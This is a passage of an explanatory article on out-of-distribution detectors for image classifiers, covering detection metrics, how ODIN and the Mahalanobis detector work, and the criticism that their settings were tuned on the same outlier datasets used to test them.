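# Tuning out-of-distribution detectors on the outlier dataset they are tested on

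## What does an out-of-distribution detector do, and how is it scored?

An out-of-distribution detector flags inputs to a trained classifier that are unlike the classifier's training data. Two detectors for image classifiers have been especially influential. *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) introduced ODIN, and *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) introduced a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how widely the data spread in each direction. For each test, both teams chose their detector's settings using images from the same outlier dataset on which they reported its score, and critics have called the resulting figures too optimistic. How much this criticism matters depends on what a detector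 is for and what its score measures.

A classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles, assigns one of those classes to every image it receives. None of them fits a photograph from SVHN, a dataset of house numbers cropped from street-level pictures, but the classifier still returns one, perhaps "truck", often with a high probability. A detector examines the same image and separately accepts or rejects it. In this example, the CIFAR-10 photographs are the in-distribution data and SVHN is the outlier set, a dataset that stands for out-of-distribution inputs in general.

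Papers differ on what counts as an outlier. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) defines outliers as inputs that differ semantically from the known categories, so no label applies. *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (Shafaei, Schmidt and Little, 2019) uses a broader definition that includes a familiar object seen from an unfamiliar angle, since that also departs from the training distribution. Experiments usually label images by the dataset they come from. When CIFAR-10 is the training dataset, for example, images from its test set count as in-distribution and images from SVHN count as outliers.

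Out-of-distribution detection entered the literature partly as a safety problem. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) listed five practical research problems about accidents in machine learning, including distributional shift, where a system meets inputs that differ from its training data. They worried especially about silent failures, such as a classifier that might give a wrong medical diagnosis with such high confidence that nobody sends the case to a human. They wanted a model that often performs well on the new inputs and gives some sign when it performs badly, so that a cautious fallback or a human can take over. ODIN's introduction cites them for the second of these goals. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, placed out-of-distribution detection under "monitoring", one of their four areas of safety research,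 and the survey *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) still pairs particular causes of distribution shift with particular safety issues. A CIFAR-10 experiment is not a safety test, but in this framing a detector is meant for inputs that nobody planned for, so it matters whether its designers had already seen the outliers used to test it.

### The maximum softmax probability

The last layer of the classifier produces ten numbers for each image $x$, one per class. These are the logits, $f_1(x), \dots, f_{10}(x)$. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that sum to one:

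$$p_i(x) = \frac{\exp f_i(x)}{\sum_{j=1}^{10} \exp f_j(x)}$$

The classifier predicts the class with the largest $p_i$. That value can be misleading as a measure of confidence because the exponential in the softmax exaggerates small differences between logits. If nine logits are 0 and the tenth is 4, the softmax gives the tenth class a probability of 86%. If the tenth logit is 6 instead, the probability is 98%.

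A detection score is a number, computed for each image, that should be higher for in-distribution images than for outliers. The detector accepts an image if its score is above a threshold and rejects it otherwise. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed the simplest score, the maximum softmax probability, which is the largest $p_i$. The classifier already computes this value, so the score requires no retraining, and its only setting is the threshold.

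When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the maximum softmax probability averaged 91%. Real digits tended to score even higher, so the AUROC (defined below) for separating the two groups was 90%, where guessing gives 50%. When they gave photographs of scenes to a CIFAR-10 classifier, the outliers averaged 72% and the AUROC was 95%. The maximum softmax probability is therefore misleading as a measure of confidence, but it ranks images by familiarity tolerably well, and later papers used it as a baseline for detectors such as ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector.

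### FPR95, TNR95 and AUROC

Accuracy is a poor measure of a detector. If one input in a hundred is an outlier, a detector that accepts everything is 99% accurate even though it detects no outliers. Hendrycks and Gimpel made this point and used measures that do not reward such a detector.

Suppose a detector has scored five CIFAR-10 photographs and five SVHN photographs, with the following (invented) results.

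| Score | Source of the image | Verdict at threshold 0.69 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | CIFAR-10 | accept |
| 0.97 | CIFAR-10 | accept |
| 0.95 | SVHN | accept (wrong) |
| 0.94 | CIFAR-10 | accept |
| 0.90 | CIFAR-10 | accept |
| 0.80 | SVHN | accept (wrong) |
| 0.70 | CIFAR-10 | accept |
| 0.65 | SVHN | reject |
| 0.55 | SVHN | reject |
| 0.40 | SVHN | reject |

FPR95 is the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, and lower is better. The threshold is set as high as possible while still accepting at least 95% of the in-distribution images. With only five such images, the detector must accept all five, so the threshold is just below 0.70. Two of the five SVHN photographs score above it (0.95 and 0.80) and are wrongly accepted, so FPR95 is 40%.

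TNR95, the true negative rate at the same threshold, is the share of outliers correctly rejected, here three of five, or 60%. It equals 100% minus FPR95. Liang and colleagues report FPR95 and Lee and colleagues report TNR95, so readers have to subtract one paper's figures from 100% to compare them with the other's.

AUROC does not require choosing a threshold. It is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. This area equals the probability that a random in-distribution image scores higher than a random outlier. With five images of each kind, there are 25 pairs. The CIFAR-10 photographs at 0.99 and 0.97 each score higher than all five SVHN photographs, those at 0.94 and 0.90 each score higher than four, and the one at 0.70 scores higher than three. The CIFAR-10 photograph therefore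 scores higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 84%.

The measures can change by very different amounts. If the lowest CIFAR-10 score falls from 0.70 to 0.50 and every other score stays the same, the threshold must drop below 0.50. Four of the five outliers then score above it, so FPR95 doubles to 80%, while AUROC falls only to 76%. FPR95 depends heavily on the lowest-scoring few per cent of ordinary images, whereas AUROC uses every pair of an ordinary image and an outlier.

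Real figures show the same thing. Lee and colleagues ran the maximum softmax probability on the running example, CIFAR-10 against SVHN, with two network designs. With a ResNet, TNR95 was 32.5% and AUROC 89.9%. With a DenseNet, TNR95 was 40.2% and AUROC again 89.9%. An AUROC of about 90% sounds respectable, yet with the ResNet about two house numbers in three still passed as CIFAR-10 material. (The threshold has a cost on the other side as well. Accepting 95% of ordinary images means rejecting 500 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test photographs, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn that too many false alarms lead operators to stop heeding them.)

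This section has so far treated in-distribution images as the positive class, as the ODIN and Mahalanobis papers do, so a false positive is an outlier that the detector accepts as in-distribution. Some papers do the opposite. Shafaei and colleagues label outliers 1 and in-distribution images 0, and Salehi and colleagues put a minus sign on the baseline score so that high values indicate outliers. Swapping the classes and reversing the sign of the score leaves AUROC unchanged, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out, but it does change FPR95. If outliers are the positive class, the threshold must catch 95% of them, and the false positives are in-distribution images rejected by mistake. In the table of ten scores, catching all five SVHN photographs means rejecting three of the five CIFAR-10 ones, so FPR95 becomes 60% instead of 40%.

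### Validation data when the outliers are unknown

Supervised learning normally splits the data into three separate sets. The training set determines the network's weights, the validation set is used to choose between settings, and the test set is used at the end to measure the result. Shafaei and colleagues, for instance, divide CIFAR-10 into 40,000 training, 10,000 validation and 10,000 test images. The separation matters because, when many settings are compared on the same images, the best one scores highest partly by chance.

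The routine is based on the assumption that all the images are independent draws from one distribution. If that holds, a good validation score predicts a good test score, which in turn predicts good performance in use.

Only the in-distribution half of a detector's data fits this description. In-distribution validation images are easy to get, since one can set aside some CIFAR-10 photographs. Liang and colleagues draw test images from a mixture of two distributions, $P$ for in-distribution images and $Q$ for outliers. In an experiment, $Q$ is a dataset such as SVHN, and the experimenter can hold back part of it for validation. In use, $Q$ is whatever appears in front of the camera, and there is no single distribution of "everything that is not CIFAR-10" from which to draw a fair sample.

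Shafaei and colleagues give three reasons to doubt the obvious remedy, which is to add an eleventh class, "None", and train on it. Someone has to decide what None contains, such as every possible array of pixels or only natural images, then capture its diversity in a finite sample, and then build a much more complex model to learn it. Liang and colleagues similarly reject retraining on outliers because there can be infinitely many kinds of them.

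*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) examines whether a learning algorithm can be guaranteed to work across many outlier distributions instead of one specified in advance. It proves that no such guarantee holds for all distributions, and gives conditions under which detection can succeed. In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026), Mondal, Xie and colleagues describe real outliers as often "unknown unknowns". They tuned several recent detectors on different outlier sets and found that the choice of set could change which detector performed best.

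### Four levels of access to outliers

Tuning outliers are the images used to choose a detector's settings, and test outliers are the images used to compute its reported score. Protocols differ in how closely the two sets may be related. The table lists protocols from most to least permissive, with SVHN as the test outliers.

| Level of access | Basis for choosing the settings | Example with SVHN as the test |
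|---|---|---|
| Oracle tuning | the test outliers themselves | the SVHN images that yield the score |
| Same-dataset tuning | held-out images from the same outlier set | other SVHN images |
| Cross-dataset tuning | a different outlier set | photographs of scenes |
| Outlier-free tuning | no real outliers | CIFAR-10 images, perhaps distorted |

Oracle tuning reports the best score that any setting reaches on the test images. Nobody can do this in deployment, but it is useful for showing the most that a detector could achieve. In *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) deliberately tuned four rival detectors this way to favour them in the comparison. An oracle-tuned score is misleading when a paper presents it as ordinary performance. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that earlier studies occasionally tuned directly on test samples,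 and its own protocol requires that the validation outliers share no class labels with the test outliers.

The word "oracle" also has a wider sense in domain generalization, the study of models that must work on sources of data absent from their training. Lee and Kang report that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021) used "oracle selection" for any choice made using data from the test domain, and asked authors to disclaim results obtained that way. By that definition, same-dataset tuning is also oracle selection, even though no image is used for both tuning and testing.

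In same-dataset tuning, the outliers used for tuning and testing are different images from the same dataset. If the test outliers come from SVHN, for example, the designers tune on other SVHN photographs, so they know in advance that the detector will be tested on house numbers. The headline results for ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector rely on this kind of tuning. It can resemble deployment, since an operator whose camera has one common fault could collect pictures of that fault in advance and tune on them. However, the safety argument for detectors concerns faults for which nobody has pictures.

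In cross-dataset tuning, designers tune the detector on outliers from a different source than the test outliers. How strict the separation is depends on the pair of datasets. Tuning on handwritten digits and testing on house numbers counts, although both sets consist of digits. Shafaei and colleagues say the two outlier sets should ideally have nothing in common, and in practice they recommend datasets whose labels do not overlap.

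Outlier-free tuning uses no real outliers. Designers may fix the settings in advance or make proxy outliers from in-distribution images, for example by adversarial perturbation, a small change computed to make the classifier err. Mondal and colleagues instead leave some classes out of training and use images from those classes as outliers.

The maximum softmax probability baseline normally gets the same FPR95 and AUROC regardless of which outliers are available for tuning. FPR95 uses a threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution images, which can be set with those images alone, and AUROC needs no threshold. Shafaei and colleagues are an exception, since they choose the threshold using tuning outliers and report accuracy. If a detector has settings besides the threshold, its lead over the baseline can depend on which outliers its designers were allowed to see.

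## How does ODIN work, and how were its settings chosen?

ODIN leaves the trained classifier unchanged and adds two steps to the maximum softmax probability method. It divides the logits by a large number, the temperature $T$, before the softmax, and it changes every pixel of the image by a tiny amount, the perturbation size $\varepsilon$, before computing the final score. *Principled Detection of Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017), the first version of the ODIN paper, presented a detector that is easy to add to any modern network and needs no retraining, but someone still has to choose $T$ and $\varepsilon$.

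### Temperature scaling

For a classifier with $N$ classes and logits $f_1(x), \dots, f_N(x)$, the temperature-scaled softmax is

$$S_i(x;T) = \frac{\exp\left(f_i(x)/T\right)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp\left(f_j(x)/T\right)}$$

At $T=1$ this is the ordinary softmax, which the classifier uses during training. The predicted class is $\hat{y}$, and its probability, $S(x;T)$, is the largest of the $N$ values. Dividing all the logits by a positive $T$ doesn't change which one is largest, so the prediction is the same at every temperature. But it can change which of two images has the higher $S(x;T)$, and both FPR95 and AUROC depend only on how the images rank.

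An invented classifier has three classes: dog, cat and truck. It gives an in-distribution photograph of a dog the logits (10, 8, 0) and an outlier the logits (6, 3, 3). The dog photograph should have the higher score.

| Temperature | Dog photograph (10, 8, 0) | Outlier (6, 3, 3) | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.909 | wrong |
| 2 | 0.727 | 0.691 | right |
| 10 | 0.457 | 0.403 | right |
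| 100 | 0.34662 | 0.34003 | right |
| 1000 | 0.33467 | 0.33400 | right |

At $T=1$ the outlier scores higher because the exponential gives nearly all the weight to the closest competitor. In the dog photograph, the logit for "cat" is only two points below the top one, which lowers the top probability by 12 percentage points. The third logit is ten points below the top, which should count as strong evidence that the network recognises something, but the ordinary softmax gives that gap almost no weight. At a high temperature, both gaps affect the score in proportion to their size.

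A Taylor expansion shows this in general. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by $\exp(f_{\hat{y}}(x)/T)$ gives

$$S(x;T) = \frac{1}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \exp\left(-\left[f_{\hat{y}}(x)-f_i(x)\right]/T\right)}$$

When $T$ is much larger than the gaps between logits, each exponent is close to zero, and $\exp(-z)$ is close to $1 - z + z^2/2$. Liang and colleagues summarise the gaps with two averages:

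$$U_1(x) = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i \neq \hat{y}} \left[f_{\hat{y}}(x) - f_i(x)\right], \qquad U_2(x) = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i \neq \hat{y}} \left[f_{\hat{y}}(x) - f_i(x)\right]^2$$

$U_1$ is the mean gap between the top logit and the rest, and $U_2$ is the mean squared gap. Substituting them in and dropping the higher-order terms gives

$$S(x;T) \approx \frac{1}{N - \frac{N-1}{T}\left(U_1 - \frac{U_2}{2T}\right)}$$

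A larger $U_1$ raises the score and a larger $U_2$ lowers it, but the temperature divides $U_2$ once more than it divides $U_1$. In the example, the dog photograph has gaps of 2 and 10, so $U_1 = 6$ and $U_2 = 52$. The outlier has two gaps of 3, so $U_1 = 3$ and $U_2 = 9$. At $T = 1000$ the bracket is $6 - 0.026$ for the photograph and $3 - 0.0045$ for the outlier, so $U_2$ has practically dropped out and the photograph wins on $U_1$. (At $T=1$ the expansion is no longer accurate, since the gaps are not small compared with $T$, but the effect of $U_2$ has the same direction.)

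Whether this helps on real images depends on how $U_1$ and $U_2$ differ between the two groups. On a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, the team found that in-distribution images tended to have a larger $U_1$ than outliers. Among images with similar $U_1$, in-distribution images also tended to have a larger $U_2$. Since $U_2$ equals the variance of the gaps plus $U_1^2$, this means their remaining logits tended to be more spread out. In the paper's example, a dog from CIFAR-10 had a logit for "cat" close to the top one, while those for "car" and "truck" were far below. An image from TinyImageNet had one large logit, and the others were close together. Classes in a training set resemble each other to different degrees, and the logits of an in-distribution image reflect this. At $T=1$ the resulting spread lowers the image's score, and a high temperature removes that penalty.

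The gain from raising $T$ levels off. The team proved that, without perturbation, the detection error approaches a constant as $T$ goes to infinity, because the ranking of images approaches their ranking by $U_1$. In the team's experiments, the curves flattened above roughly $T = 100$. Salehi and colleagues likewise describe ODIN as insensitive to $T$ once $T$ is large enough for the Taylor approximation to hold.

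They also distinguish this use of temperature from confidence calibration, which adjusts a classifier's probabilities until, for example, 80% of the predictions made with 80% confidence are correct. Calibration uses a much lower temperature. At $T = 1000$, every score lies just above $1/N$, which is 0.1 for CIFAR-10, so the scores are useful only for ranking images and can't be read as the probability that a prediction is correct.

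### The perturbation step

Before the final score, ODIN replaces the image $x$ with a slightly altered image $\tilde{x}$:

$$\tilde{x} = x - \varepsilon \, \operatorname{sign}\left(-\nabla_x \log S(x;T)\right)$$

Here $\nabla_x \log S(x;T)$ is the gradient of the log-score with respect to the image, a list with one number per pixel value. A CIFAR-sized image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, so the list has 3,072 numbers. Each number is the rate at which the log-score changes as that pixel value increases. The sign function keeps only the direction of change, +1 or −1. The two minus signs in the formula cancel, so each pixel value moves by exactly $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the score. The formula includes them because $-\log S(x;T)$ is the cross-entropy loss for the predicted class. Standard software computes the gradient of this loss, and subtracting the gradient's sign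 lowers the loss.

ODIN perturbs the input to raise the probability of the class the network has already predicted, so it needs no label and can be applied to outliers too. An adversarial perturbation uses the same arithmetic to lower the probability of the true class.

The changes are very small. In the team's code release, *ODIN*, $\varepsilon$ applies to pixel values between 0 and 1, so a typical setting of 0.0014 is about a third of one step on the usual 256-step brightness scale. The code runs the image through the network once to find the predicted class, runs a backward pass to get the gradient, alters the image, and runs the network again to get the score. If the detector accepts the image, the system classifies the unaltered image, so the perturbation doesn't affect the classifier's accuracy.

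Raising every image's score would be useless if all the scores rose equally. For small $\varepsilon$,

$$\log S(\tilde{x};T) \approx \log S(x;T) + \varepsilon \left\lVert \nabla_x \log S(x;T) \right\rVert_1$$

where the last factor, the 1-norm, is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Every pixel change pushes the score up, by $\varepsilon$ times the steepness in that pixel, and the sum adds up all these pushes. Images on which the score is steep gain more than images on which it is flat. Liang and colleagues measured the norms and found that CIFAR-10 images tended to have larger ones than most outliers did. When a CIFAR-10 image and an outlier had the same score beforehand, the CIFAR-10 image still tended to have the larger norm, so the perturbation pulls apart pairs that temperature scaling leaves tied.

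The two approximations can be combined. At high temperature, $\log S$ is a constant plus a multiple of $U_1$, so ODIN ranks images approximately by

$$U_1(x) + \varepsilon \left\lVert \nabla_x U_1(x) \right\rVert_1$$

In this form, $\varepsilon$ sets how much weight the steepness gets relative to the mean gap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a CIFAR-10 photograph and an outlier both have $U_1 = 6$, with gradient norms of 1,000 and 400. At $\varepsilon = 0.0014$ the photograph's value rises to 7.4 and the outlier's to 6.56, so a threshold can separate them. If the outlier came from a dataset where its norm was 1,500, its value would rise to 8.1, above the photograph's. For that dataset the best $\varepsilon$ might well be zero. The best weight depends on how steep the score is on the outliers, which nobody can measure without having some of them.

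Too large an $\varepsilon$ worsens detection even when the gradients are larger for the familiar images. The gradient describes how the score changes only close to $x$. Over a longer step, the terms that the approximation leaves out begin to matter, and the score may no longer rise in proportion to the gradient's norm. Liang and colleagues saw performance fall at large $\varepsilon$ and gave this as the likely reason.

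The useful range of $\varepsilon$ can be narrow. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021) tested ODIN on two networks, one trained on all the training images and the other on only a tenth of them, with CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data, SVHN as the outliers and $T$ fixed at 1000. The $\varepsilon$ that worked best for each network gave poor results on the other. The paper concludes that the best value depends on the network, the pair of datasets and the training images sampled, and that there is a principled way to set $T$ without outliers but not $\varepsilon$. Some later detectors set $\varepsilon$ without outliers, but ODIN's designers had no such method in 2017, so they searched for a value.

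### The search for T and ε

The team trained two kinds of network, a DenseNet and a Wide ResNet, on CIFAR-10 and again on CIFAR-100, a dataset of the same size with 100 classes. SVHN was not among its outlier sets. For each of the four networks it used seven others:

- TinyImageNet, 10,000 test photographs from 200 classes of objects, in two versions. In "crop" each image is a random 32 × 32 patch of the photograph, and in "resize" it is the whole photograph shrunk to that size.
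- LSUN, 10,000 test photographs of scenes such as bedrooms and kitchens, in the same two versions.
- iSUN, 8,925 photographs of scenes, shrunk.
- Two sets of random noise, one with uniform and one with Gaussian pixel values.

For each outlier set, the team held out 1,000 images at random as tuning outliers. It then tried all 210 combinations of ten temperatures (1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50, 100, 200, 500 and 1000) and 21 evenly spaced values of $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 0.004. It chose the combination with the lowest FPR95 on the tuning outliers and used it to compute the reported score on the set's remaining images.

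ODIN's settings were tuned on the same outlier datasets used to test it, separately for each of the 28 pairings of four networks with seven outlier sets. *Generalized ODIN* (2020), a follow-up by a different group, also describes ODIN as choosing $\varepsilon$ from a list of 21 values separately for each outlier dataset, using a validation set that is half in-distribution images and half outliers.

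*ODIN* gives less detail about the in-distribution half of the tuning data. Its code skips the first 1,000 CIFAR test images as well as the first 1,000 outliers, so those CIFAR images were probably used for tuning. That leaves 9,000 CIFAR images and 9,000 outliers for computing the score, or 7,925 outliers for iSUN.

Liang and colleagues varied the number of tuning outliers from 200 to 2,000 on the CIFAR-10 DenseNet and found that FPR95 stabilized once the number exceeded 1,000. An operator would therefore need about 1,000 examples of the expected outliers to repeat the procedure.

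The search changed between versions of the paper. In the first version, the team set the temperature $T$ "sufficiently large" without searching over it, and chose only $\varepsilon$, by the lowest detection error (the lowest overall error rate that any threshold gives when half the images are outliers). The full grid was added later, but some published settings don't fit it. The grid's values of $\varepsilon$ are 0.0002 apart, yet the appendix lists 0.0005 and 0.0011 for the Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10. Both values also appear in the code release, so they probably come from an earlier search that used different steps.

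### The settings for each outlier set

A table in the paper's appendix lists the best-performing settings. It gives $\varepsilon$ for three of the four networks, and the temperature is 1000 except where noted.

| Outlier set | DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | DenseNet, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet (crop) | 0.0014 | 0.0005 | 0.0020 |
| TinyImageNet (resize) | 0.0014 | 0.0011 | 0.0022 |
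| LSUN (crop) | 0 | 0 | 0.0038 |
| LSUN (resize) | 0.0014 | 0.0006 | 0.0018 |
| iSUN | 0.0014 | 0.0008 | 0.0020 |
| Uniform noise | 0.0014 | 0.0014 | 0.0024 (T = 1) |
| Gaussian noise | 0.0014 | 0.0014 | 0.0028 (T = 1) |

For the CIFAR-10 DenseNet, the network behind the headline result, six of the seven searches produced the same detector. The search on LSUN (crop) produced a different one, which uses no perturbation. The other two columns each contain six different detectors for seven outlier sets, and the results list them all under the name ODIN.

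The best $\varepsilon$ can change even when the outlier images come from the same photographs, as they do in the cropped and resized versions of LSUN. On the CIFAR-10 DenseNet, cropping the photographs instead of shrinking them lowers the best $\varepsilon$ from 0.0014 to 0. On CIFAR-100, it raises the best $\varepsilon$ from 0.0018 to 0.0038, close to the upper end of the search range. No one could have predicted either change from the general argument about gradients.

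On CIFAR-100, tuning on noise images also changed the chosen temperature. The case for a high $T$ assumes that in-distribution images have the larger mean gap, and noise can violate that assumption. The maximum softmax probability of the CIFAR-100 DenseNet had an AUROC of 30.5% on Gaussian noise, so noise usually scored higher than real photographs. The first version of the paper fixed $T$ at a high value, and ODIN still accepted 99.8% of the uniform-noise images and all of the Gaussian ones. Once the grid included $T = 1$, the search selected it for both noise sets.

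In a related experiment, the team trained a DenseNet on 80 of the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. The search again chose $T=1$ for noise, with $\varepsilon=0.0028$ for uniform noise and $\varepsilon=0.0026$ for Gaussian noise. With these settings, FPR95 fell from 100% to 0.9% on uniform noise and from 98.5% to 1.2% on Gaussian noise. For photographs from TinyImageNet, LSUN and iSUN, the search chose $T=1000$ for the same network. Someone using this detector would have to choose between 1 and 1000 before knowing whether the next unfamiliar input would be noise or a photograph.

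The values in the code release differ again. For the CIFAR-100 DenseNet, the recommended $\varepsilon$ is 0.0014 for TinyImageNet (crop) and 0.0028 for everything else, with $T = 1000$ throughout. According to the release's instructions, the best $\varepsilon$ is specific to the model and needs tuning.

### The reported scores

The headline result is for the CIFAR-10 DenseNet with TinyImageNet (crop) as the outliers. FPR95 fell from 34.7% with the maximum softmax probability (the baseline) to 4.3% with ODIN, and AUROC rose from 95.3% to 99.1%. Of 9,000 test outliers, the baseline wrongly accepted about 3,120 and ODIN about 390. The table gives FPR95 for both CIFAR-10 networks, with the baseline first.

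| Outlier set | DenseNet, baseline → ODIN | Wide ResNet, baseline → ODIN |
|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet (crop) | 34.7% → 4.3% | 38.9% → 23.4% |
| TinyImageNet (resize) | 40.8% → 7.5% | 45.6% → 25.5% |
| LSUN (crop) | 39.3% → 8.7% | 35.0% → 21.8% |
| LSUN (resize) | 33.6% → 3.8% | 35.0% → 17.6% |
| iSUN | 37.2% → 6.3% | 40.6% → 21.3% |
| Uniform noise | 23.5% → 0.0% | 1.6% → 0.0% |
| Gaussian noise | 12.3% → 0.0% | 0.3% → 0.0% |

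ODIN beats the baseline in every row, but by how much depends heavily on the network. The Wide ResNet classifies slightly better (3.7% test error on CIFAR-10, against 4.8% for the other network), but with it ODIN still fails to flag about one in five outlier photographs.

The LSUN (crop) row isolates the effect of temperature, since $\varepsilon$ is zero for both networks. On the DenseNet, dividing the logits by 1000 lowered FPR95 from 39.3% to 8.7%. This is consistent with Salehi and colleagues' view that temperature scaling generally separates in-distribution inputs from outliers more than the perturbation does. The effect of temperature also matters for the dispute about tuning, because the choice of temperature mostly does not depend on the outlier set. The main exception in the appendix is noise on CIFAR-100.

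Gains were much smaller when the outliers resembled the training data. With CIFAR-100 as the outlier set for a CIFAR-10 DenseNet, FPR95 fell from 57.1% to 47.2%. With the datasets swapped, it fell only from 81.8% to 81.4%. With the 20 left-out classes of CIFAR-100 as outliers for the 80-class DenseNet, the search selected $T = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.0002$, almost the plain baseline, and FPR95 fell from 84.1% to 81.1%. None of the 210 combinations helped much with these 1,000 images, so tuning on the right outliers does not guarantee a good score.

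The headline result does not depend on a finely chosen $\varepsilon$. In the first version of the paper, the team plotted results for the same pair of datasets at $\varepsilon = 0.0012$ and got an FPR95 of 4.2%. The team also took settings tuned on one outlier set and tested them on the others, and many scores for the CIFAR-10 DenseNet stayed the same.

Other researchers soon adopted ODIN's search for settings along with the detector. *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2017) used ODIN to test a new way of training classifiers. It tried five temperatures and a few values of $\varepsilon$ up to 0.001, and chose the settings with the lowest detection error on a validation set. Detection error counts outliers that the detector accepts, so the validation set must have contained outliers.

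In a revised version of their ODIN paper, Liang and colleagues replaced the separate searches with tuning on iSUN alone, and they no longer report a test score for iSUN. They use $T = 1000$ everywhere, with $\varepsilon = 0.0014$ for the CIFAR-10 DenseNet and 0.002 for the CIFAR-100 DenseNet, and keep each network's setting the same for every outlier set. This report calls that cross-dataset tuning. The headline result is still a drop from 34.7% to 4.3%, because $\varepsilon = 0.0014$ was already the value chosen for TinyImageNet (crop).

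## How does the Mahalanobis detector work, and what was fitted on outliers?

While ODIN scores an image by the classifier's output, the Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues uses the network's features, which are the numbers each layer computes from an image. It measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training images in several layers, then takes a weighted sum of these distances. Lee and colleagues estimated nearly all of the detector's parameters from in-distribution data. The exceptions were the perturbation size and the layer weights, which they fitted using images from the same outlier dataset as the test images.

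### Distance to the nearest class

The simplest version of the detector uses only the penultimate layer, the last one before the logits. In the team's ResNet, this layer turns each image $x$ into a list of 512 numbers, $f(x)$. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the detector needs ten class means, one for each class $c$, and a single covariance matrix that describes how the features spread around those means:

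$$\hat{\mu}_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} f(x_i), \qquad \hat{\Sigma} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}\left(f(x_i)-\hat{\mu}_c\right)\left(f(x_i)-\hat{\mu}_c\right)^{\top}$$

Here $y_i$ is the class of training image $x_i$, $N_c$ is the number of training images in class $c$, and $N$ is the total. Dogs and trucks have different means, but the detector assumes that both classes spread around their means in the same way. The score is the negative squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

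$$M(x) = \max_c \; -\left(f(x)-\hat{\mu}_c\right)^{\top}\hat{\Sigma}^{-1}\left(f(x)-\hat{\mu}_c\right)$$

The score is near zero for an image close to some class and very negative for an image far from every class.

The inverse covariance matrix is what distinguishes this from ordinary (Euclidean) distance. Suppose a layer has only two features, which usually rise and fall together within each class, so that

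$$\hat{\Sigma} = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat{\Sigma}^{-1} = \frac{1}{9}\begin{pmatrix} 5 & -4 \\ -4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The dog mean is at (0, 0) and the truck mean is at (10, 0). Two new images have these invented features:

| Image | Features | Euclidean distance to dog mean | Squared Mahalanobis distance to dog mean | Squared Mahalanobis distance to truck mean | Score |
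|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 3) | 4.2 | 2 | 50.9 | −2 |
| B | (2, −2) | 2.8 | 8 | 23.6 | −8 |

B is closer to the dogs by Euclidean distance, but A is closer by Mahalanobis distance because its two features are high together, as they often are in training images, while B has one high and one low. The training images have a variance of 9 along the diagonal on which both features rise and a variance of 1 across it. A's squared Euclidean distance of 18 is entirely along the diagonal, so its squared Mahalanobis distance is 18/9 = 2. B's squared Euclidean distance of 8 is entirely across the diagonal, so its squared Mahalanobis distance is 8/1 = 8.

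The same calculation works in 512 dimensions. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal direction of the features, and $y_i$ is now the image's displacement from the class mean in that direction, the squared distance is $\sum_i y_i^2/\lambda_i$. A small displacement can therefore add a lot to the distance if the training images hardly vary in that direction.

Lee and colleagues had a theoretical reason to expect such a score to work. If the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution and all classes share the covariance $\Sigma$, Bayes' rule makes the probability of class $c$ proportional to

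$$\exp\left(\mu_c^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}f(x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\mu_c^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c + \log\beta_c\right)$$

where $\beta_c$ is the share of images that belong to class $c$. The term that is quadratic in $f(x)$ is the same for every class, so it cancels. What remains is a softmax over linear functions of the features, the same form as the classifier's last layer. The team concluded that the features of a trained softmax classifier might be Gaussian too. This is a weak argument, since Gaussian features lead to a softmax but a softmax does not require Gaussian features. As a check, the team assigned each test image to the class with the nearest mean, by Mahalanobis distance, and got about the same accuracy as the softmax.

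*Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (Kamoi and Kobayashi, 2020) argues that the score works because it uses directions that matter little for classification. Kamoi and Kobayashi split the 512 principal directions of a CIFAR-10 ResNet into the first nine, which explain about 70% of the variance, and the remaining 503. A classifier that used only the first nine was 94.1% accurate, as good as one that used all 512, while one that used only the other 503 was 20.5% accurate. But the 503 directions were better at detecting SVHN's house numbers, with an AUROC of 94.1%, compared with 88.1% for the first nine, 93.9% for the full Mahalanobis distance and 89.3% for the Euclidean distance. Replacing the ten class means with one overall mean also gave 93.9%, so the detector barely needs the classes on which Lee and colleagues based their argument.

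So far the detector needs no outliers. Anyone can compute the means and covariance from the classifier and its training images, and the score's only setting is the threshold.

### Perturbation and several layers

The first addition is an input perturbation much like ODIN's. The detector finds the nearest class $\hat{c}$ and moves every pixel value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that brings the features closer to that class:

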